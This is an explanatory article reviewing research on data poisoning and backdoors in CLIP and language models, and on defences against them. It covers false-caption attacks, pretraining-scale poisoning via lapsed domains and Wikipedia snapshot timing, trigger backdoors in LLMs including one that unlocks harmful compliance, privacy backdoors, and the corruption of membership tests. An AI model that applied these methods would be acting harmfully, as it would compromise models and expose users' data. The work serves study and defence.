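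In the main text, the picture embeddings differ more than the caption embeddings on both datasets, and the team concludes that the image encoder may be more affected. Because the differences were small, they repeated the Flickr-PASCAL experiment five times. The appendix reports the opposite result, with averages of 0.103 for text and 0.094 for images, and concludes that text changes more. If the two encoders were equally affected, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about seven times in 1,000 (*p* = 0.0071).

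The team then balanced each dataset by using one caption per picture instead of five, and the distance was again larger for the image encoder. On Flickr-PASCAL, the distances were 0.044 for text and 0.047 for images. On COCO, they were 0.047 and 0.064. The published ICML version keeps all these results and both conclusions but doesn't explain the conflict.

Consistent distances wouldn't have settled the question anyway, because two models trained on the same clean data can also differ somewhat. The paper doesn't compare two such models, so it can't show how much of the distance comes from the poison. The team also found that CLIP's picture embeddings are more spread out than its caption embeddings, so moving a picture by 0.05 may affect search results less than moving a caption by the same amount.

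Another experiment measures the effect on search directly. The team repeated the one-class attack while freezing one encoder, so that fine-tuning could change only the other. These are averages over five runs on Flickr-PASCAL:

| Encoders that fine-tuning could change | Hit@1 | Hit@10 | MinRank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.208 | 0.958 | 2.4 |
| Image only | 0.130 | 0.955 | 2.8 |
| Text only | 0.251 | 0.883 | 3.8 |
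| Neither | 0.000 | 0.019 | 83.6 |

The comparison shows most clearly that poisoning either encoder alone is enough to misdirect searches. Poisoning the text encoder put an aeroplane first more often, but it also left more captions with no aeroplane in the first ten results (about 12%, compared with 4.5% for the image encoder). Poisoning the image encoder therefore gave the better average position. A single run on COCO showed the same pattern, with average positions of 17.6 for the image encoder and 23.2 for the text encoder. The difference in first-place results was only about eight captions to two, out of 250. Which encoder is more vulnerable depends on whether the attacker cares more about the first result or the average position.

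The average position, 47.9 in the main text, varied across these repeated runs with a standard deviation of 20. With both encoders frozen, the model should rank the same pictures the same way each time. Something else must have changed between runs, perhaps the choice of test pictures, but the paper doesn't specify what.

### Filtering out mismatched pairs

The team's first defence is to remove suspicious pairs before training. A separate pretrained CLIP model computes embeddings for each picture and its caption, and the developer discards any pair whose cosine distance is above a threshold. On Flickr-PASCAL, the distances centred on about 0.75 for clean pairs and about 0.85 for poisoned pairs, so the team set the threshold at 0.80. After filtering, Hit@10 for the one-class attack fell from 0.936 to 0.016, and the average position of the first aeroplane moved from 2.2 back to 49.6. Ordinary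 searches worked about as well as they did with a clean model. The paper doesn't report how many clean pairs the filter removed.

With the filter, the model scored 0.016, close to the 0.032 that the original CLIP scored on sheep captions, which suggests that the filter returned the model to normal. This comparison is fairer than the one Ziqing Yang and colleagues make with the clean model's 0.200, because that baseline comes from randomly chosen captions, some of which are about aeroplanes.

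A real developer would find it harder to choose the threshold than the team did, because the team could see the distances for both honest and planted pairs. The team suggests that a developer label a random sample by hand, but at a poisoning rate of 0.08%, a sample of 1,000 pairs would contain, on average, less than one planted pair. The developer would therefore have to set the threshold using honest pairs and ordinary mistakes.

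The filter also depends on a trustworthy scoring model. If that model had learned from the same poisoned web pages, it might rate a picture of an aeroplane as a good match for a caption about sheep. The team acknowledges that the filter works because their attack pairs pictures with captions that don't fit them. They expect more advanced attacks, but didn't test one designed to get past the filter. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) has since reported poisoning CLIP during pretraining and evading three newer defences.

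### Fine-tuning on clean data

The other defence fine-tunes the poisoned model on clean data from Visual Genome. On Flickr-PASCAL, the attack's Hit@10 fell from 0.936 to 0.032 within 50 training steps, or about 6,400 image-text pairs. After the full fine-tuning, ordinary image search scored slightly lower than with the clean model on Flickr-PASCAL (0.954 compared with 0.971) but higher on COCO (0.945 compared with 0.836).

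The attack's remaining success depends on the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps. After five epochs, its Hit@10 was 0.048 at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and 0.008 at 10⁻⁴. At 10⁻³ it was still 0.472, even though the first aeroplane's average position had fallen to 89. The team considers 10⁻⁴ the best setting, but reports the effect on ordinary searches only for 10⁻⁵.

This defence requires a dataset that the developer knows to be clean. Visual Genome was clean here only because the team had not poisoned it, as they did in the transfer test. The models may also have recovered quickly partly because they had been trained on a huge collection of captioned pictures before a short fine-tuning introduced the false association, so a little clean data may have been enough to restore what they had learned earlier. A model might be harder to repair if the false captions had been present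 throughout its original training.

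## Do the findings hold for large pretrained models?

Neither paper poisoned a large model's original training. Chen and colleagues trained classifiers on about 10,000 pictures, mostly by adding two layers to a fixed public encoder. Ziqing Yang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP after OpenAI had trained it on 400 million captioned pictures. Poisoning that first stage could be easier, because an untrained model has no earlier knowledge to contradict a false caption, or harder, because the attacker's samples would be mixed with far more clean ones.

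### Poisoning CLIP from the start

For *ToxicTextCLIP*, Xin Yao and colleagues trained CLIP models from scratch on one million captioned web pictures from CC3M and on another million from the Flickr collection YFCC. They chose 24 pictures at random, assigned each a random wrong category, and planted 35 false captions for each. The attack succeeded if the trained model put the picture in the assigned category.

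Ziqing Yang and colleagues' method served as the baseline. It uses existing captions about the wrong category without selecting among them, and it worked on 15 of the 24 pictures with CC3M and 16 with YFCC. The newer attack selects captions whose incidental details also suit the category, then generates more like them. It worked on 23 pictures with CC3M and 22 with YFCC.

Poisoning with false captions can therefore work during pretraining. But this experiment tested only the attack on a single picture, and it measured classification instead of search, so it doesn't show whether an attacker could make every description of a sheep bring up aeroplanes. The models were also weak, having trained on one four-hundredth as many image-caption pairs as the original CLIP. Even without poison, they scored only 33% (CC3M) and 11% (YFCC) on the team's test of ordinary classification.

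Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues came much closer to full scale. They trained a CLIP model on LAION-400M, which is about as large as OpenAI's dataset, after replacing 1,000 pictures (0.00025% of the collection) in their own copy. The pictures were all on lapsed domains that an attacker could have bought for $1,000 in total, and their captions already named the category the attacker wanted. The model put a chosen picture in the wrong category 60% of the time, but the test used ten categories, so that figure may rest on only a few pictures. In a separate test, also with 1,000 replaced pictures, they got an image generator's safety filter to flag a chosen picture as unsafe more than 90% of the time.

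These aims resemble Ziqing Yang and colleagues' attack with one target image. They have little to do with Chen and colleagues' privacy attack.

### Does a larger dataset need more poison?

The main attack by Ziqing Yang and colleagues used a poisoning rate of 0.08%. At that rate, an attacker would need 320,000 false pairs to poison a dataset of 400 million. If success depends on the number of false pairs rather than their share of the dataset, the 125 used in the original attack might be enough.

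For one kind of attack on language models, success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports this result for models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, trained from scratch. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, planted documents in which a trigger phrase preceded gibberish, then tested whether the trained model would produce gibberish after the same phrase. The attack failed with 100 planted documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

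The pattern held for two other triggers. One made a model switch from English to German. The other, planted during fine-tuning, made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language switch, at a rate that depended on how the team had mixed the poison into the data.

An attacker might well manage to place 250 documents. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues found a way to do it through Wikipedia, which publishes snapshots that many developers use for training. The snapshot software copies articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can edit a page shortly before the software copies it. The snapshot keeps the edit even if editors undo it minutes later.

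It is less clear what such an attacker could achieve. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that producing gibberish is much easier than stealing data, and that the largest model in the experiment was far smaller than frontier models.

A fixed number of false captions may also not be enough for the attack on image search. A trigger phrase or a single target picture appears almost nowhere in clean data, so adding more clean data does little to contradict what the model has learned about it. But a dataset ten times as large probably has about ten times as many correctly captioned sheep, and the attacker may need more false captions to outweigh them, though none of these experiments tests this.

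### Defences during and after pretraining

Wenhan Yang and colleagues designed two defences for CLIP's pretraining. RoCLIP keeps a pool of captions from recent batches. At intervals, it replaces each picture's own caption with the one in the pool that best matches the picture, so a picture of an aeroplane captioned as sheep will probably get a caption about aircraft. SafeCLIP first trains the image and text encoders separately, then sorts the pairs by how well the picture and caption match. It uses only the well-matched pairs to train the model to connect pictures with text.

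CleanCLIP, by Hritik Bansal and colleagues, repairs a model after pretraining by fine-tuning each encoder separately on clean data, which should weaken false links between them. Yao's team ran it with 100,000 clean pairs.

These are the shares of the 24 pictures on which each attack succeeded:

| Defence | Ziqing Yang and colleagues' method, CC3M | *ToxicTextCLIP*, CC3M | Ziqing Yang and colleagues' method, YFCC | *ToxicTextCLIP*, YFCC |
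|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 95.8% | 66.7% | 91.7% |
| RoCLIP | 33.3% | 70.8% | 50.0% | 75.0% |
| CleanCLIP | 45.8% | 75.0% | 58.3% | 83.3% |
| SafeCLIP | 25.0% | 64.2% | 16.7% | 54.2% |

The newer attack did better in all eight comparisons, and no defence kept its success rate below 50%. The differences between defences are less certain, because each picture counts for more than four percentage points. The 25% success rate against SafeCLIP on CC3M is six pictures out of 24, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 12% and 45%. The 64.2% must be a misprint, since no whole number of pictures out of 24 gives that figure.

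In Ziqing Yang and colleagues' own tests, fine-tuning on clean pairs almost eliminated the attack. On CC3M, however, CleanCLIP reduced their method's successes only from 15 pictures to 11. Poisoning during pretraining may explain the difference, but the two experiments also used different repair methods and measured different things. *ToxicTextCLIP* doesn't include a test of Ziqing Yang and colleagues' other defence, which uses a separate CLIP model to discard mismatched pairs. That defence might still work, since the newer captions also describe the wrong category.

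### Matching parts of a picture to words

RoCLIP compares a whole picture with a whole caption, and may miss a mismatch in one part. Tong Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment*, compare patches of the picture with individual words. If *s*ᵤᵥ is the similarity between patch *u* and word *v*, the distance between the picture and the caption is roughly

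min Σ *T*ᵤᵥ (1 − *s*ᵤᵥ),

where *T*ᵤᵥ is the weight that the method gives to matching that patch with that word. The weights have to cover every patch and every word, and the method looks for the cheapest way to do this.

Suppose a picture has two patches, an aeroplane and some grass, and that similarity is 0.9 for a correct match and 0.1 for a wrong one, which gives distances of 0.1 and 0.9. The best matching with the words "aeroplane" and "grass" has an average distance of 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.1. With "sheep" and "grass", the average is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, because the aeroplane has to be matched with "sheep". The defence, called OTCCLIP, then trains each picture with the closest caption from a pool of 10,000.

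In tests on one million CC3M pairs, attacks on single pictures succeeded 93.75% of the time with no defence, 56.25% with RoCLIP, 6.25% with SafeCLIP and never with OTCCLIP. On the smaller COCO dataset, OTCCLIP reduced the success rate from 68.75% to 6.25%. All these figures are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that the team used 16 pictures. If so, OTCCLIP and SafeCLIP may differ by only one picture on CC3M. The paper gives the poisoning rate for these attacks as 0.05% in one place and 0.5% in another.

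OTCCLIP didn't make the models less accurate, but it needs more computing power, which could limit its use on very large datasets. Tong Zhang and colleagues didn't test it against *ToxicTextCLIP*'s better-chosen captions, which had more than doubled the attack's success against SafeCLIP.

### Finding planted pictures before training again

A developer could instead remove the poisoned pictures and retrain the model. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) train a CLIP model on the suspect data and then look for pictures whose embeddings are unusually far from their neighbours. The method works because poisoned pictures are rare. If they make up 0.01% of the data, a random batch of 1,024 pictures will usually contain at most one. The poisoned picture's nearest neighbours in the batch are then clean pictures, which the model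 has placed some distance away.

In their test of an attack on a single picture, a planted sample looked more unusual than a clean one 99.96% of the time with one type of image encoder and 98.51% with another. For attacks that use a visual trigger, removing the most unusual 10% of CC3M and retraining cut most success rates to below 1%, with little loss of accuracy. Checking the dataset took 15 minutes on four graphics processors, but first they had to train a model, which took about 100 processor-hours.

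Most of the pairs the filter removes are harmless. The team had 2.3 million pairs, so at a poisoning rate of 0.01%, about 230 of the 230,000 discarded pairs would be poisoned. Some of the others are worth removing anyway, such as notices that an image is no longer available.

The detector also found a problem in CC3M that nobody seems to have planted. The dataset contained 798 similar pictures of a birthday cake, all with the same caption. The team reconstructed a visual pattern from a public CLIP model trained on a related dataset. Adding this pattern to other pictures controlled how the model classified them 98.9% of the time. Repetition in ordinary web data can evidently have the same effect as an attack.

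Huang and colleagues tested repeated copies of one picture and pictures with triggers. The broader attack by Ziqing Yang and colleagues uses many different, ordinary photographs of aeroplanes, which might not stand out in the same way.

### A pretrained model that exposes its next user's data

In Chen and colleagues' attack, the attacker has to add samples to the victim's training data. In *Privacy Backdoors*, Yuxin Wen and colleagues assume that the victim's data is clean and the attacker tampers with the pretrained model. The attacker uploads the tampered model to a public site, where a victim downloads it and then fine-tunes it on private data. The attacker then queries the fine-tuned model to find out which records the victim used.

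The attacker starts with a list of records that the victim might have. For CLIP, the attacker trains the model to do badly on those records while still doing well on other data, by minimising

α × (average loss on other data) − (1 − α) × (average loss on the listed records).

The team set α to 0.5. All the listed records then begin with a high loss. Fine-tuning sharply lowers the loss on records in the victim's data, while the loss on the others stays high, which makes the two groups easier to tell apart.

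This worked poorly for language models, so the team did the opposite and made the model memorise the listed records in advance. Fine-tuning then reinforces its memory of the records the victim uses, and the model gradually forgets the others.

In this table, the figure before each arrow is for an untampered model:

| Model and private data | TPR at 1% FPR | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, CIFAR-10 | 2.6% → 13.1% | 0.511 → 0.680 |
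| CLIP, ImageNet | 18.8% → 50.3% | 0.744 → 0.932 |
| GPT-Neo-125M, personal details | 4.9% → 87.4% | 0.860 → 0.995 |
| ClinicalBERT, invented patient records | 2.4% → 93.3% | 0.519 → 0.991 |

Victims would have little reason to suspect tampering, because after fine-tuning the tampered CLIP model's accuracy on ImageNet was 74.8%, compared with 75.0% for the clean one. The personal details in the GPT-Neo test came from a public privacy dataset, and the team put ten copies of each record into the fine-tuning data, which makes memorisation easier than if each record appeared once. However, GPT-Neo-125M is a very small model, and larger ones, up to 2.7 billion parameters, generally leaked more.

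The attack also exposed personal details from the same dataset that weren't on the attacker's list, with a TPR of about 66%. The attacker therefore needs to know what kind of data the victim has, but not necessarily the exact records.

The results depend heavily on how the victim fine-tunes the model. When only a final layer was trained on top of a fixed CLIP encoder, which is close to Chen and colleagues' main set-up, the TPR on ImageNet still rose from 2.4% to 32.4%. For language models, LoRA, a popular method that trains a small set of added weights, gave similar figures. With 4-bit QLoRA, a version that also stores the model at very low precision, the TPR rose only from 1.6% to 4.9%.

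These results extend Chen and colleagues' point, that poisoning can amplify membership exposure, to pretrained image-text and language models, but they don't show that planted samples can expose the pretraining data. The remedy also differs. Developers could publish a checksum, a short code computed from the model file, so that users can detect an altered copy. A checksum would not help if the original publisher was the attacker or if the training code had been tampered with. In *A Method to Facilitate Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Learning Models*, tampered code let an attacker identify over 99% of members at a 0.1% false positive rate, while standard privacy tests showed nothing unusual.

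### Can a membership test serve as evidence?

Poison can also make membership tests give the wrong answer. In *What Really is a Member?*, Neal Mangaokar and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia, an open language model with 6.9 billion parameters, on 100,000 ordinary texts and 500 test records. They counted a text as a member if it shared any run of seven tokens (words or parts of words) with the training data, so that a text wouldn't be treated as absent just because someone changed a comma.

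For each member, they replaced a matching training text with another that still overlapped with the member but left little trace of it in the model. For each non-member, they planted ten texts that had no such overlap but affected the model as if they did. They then ran several standard tests, the best of which compares the model's loss on a text with another model's. Its AUC fell from 0.647 on clean data to 0.089 after poisoning, which means it wrongly ranked a non-member above a member about 91% of the time.

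Combining evidence from many records didn't help. A method that tests whole datasets gave a *p*-value of 0.007 for members before poisoning, which correctly indicated that the model had trained on them. After poisoning, the *p*-value was 0.999 for members and below 0.001 for non-members.

The team also proved that more accurate tests can be more vulnerable. Let a test's advantage be the difference between the average scores of members and non-members. Then

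advantage on clean data + advantage on poisoned data ≤ δ,

where δ measures how imperfectly the planted texts imitate the effect of the texts they stand in for. If the imitation is perfect, δ is zero. A test that scores members 0.2 higher on clean data must then score them at least 0.2 lower on poisoned data. The experiment on personal records followed this pattern, with the best test on clean data becoming the worst after poisoning.

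People might want to use these tests in copyright disputes to show that a company trained a model on a particular book. Mangaokar and colleagues describe an author who plants text online that doesn't overlap with the book but makes the test report that the model learned from it, so an honest company could appear guilty. In a fairness audit, a company might need to show that it had used data about a minority group, but someone could plant text that makes the test miss those records.

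The team tested only fine-tuning, because repeating the experiment on pretraining would have cost too much. Ten planted texts might have much less effect among billions of web pages. But a court or an auditor would still need some assurance that nobody had tampered with the data, which a test of the model's outputs can't provide. Inspecting the training data would be more direct, if the developer has kept it and will hand it over. Even without poison, the best test in this experiment ranked a text from outside the training data above one from inside it about 35% of the time, so its results are weak evidence about any single text.
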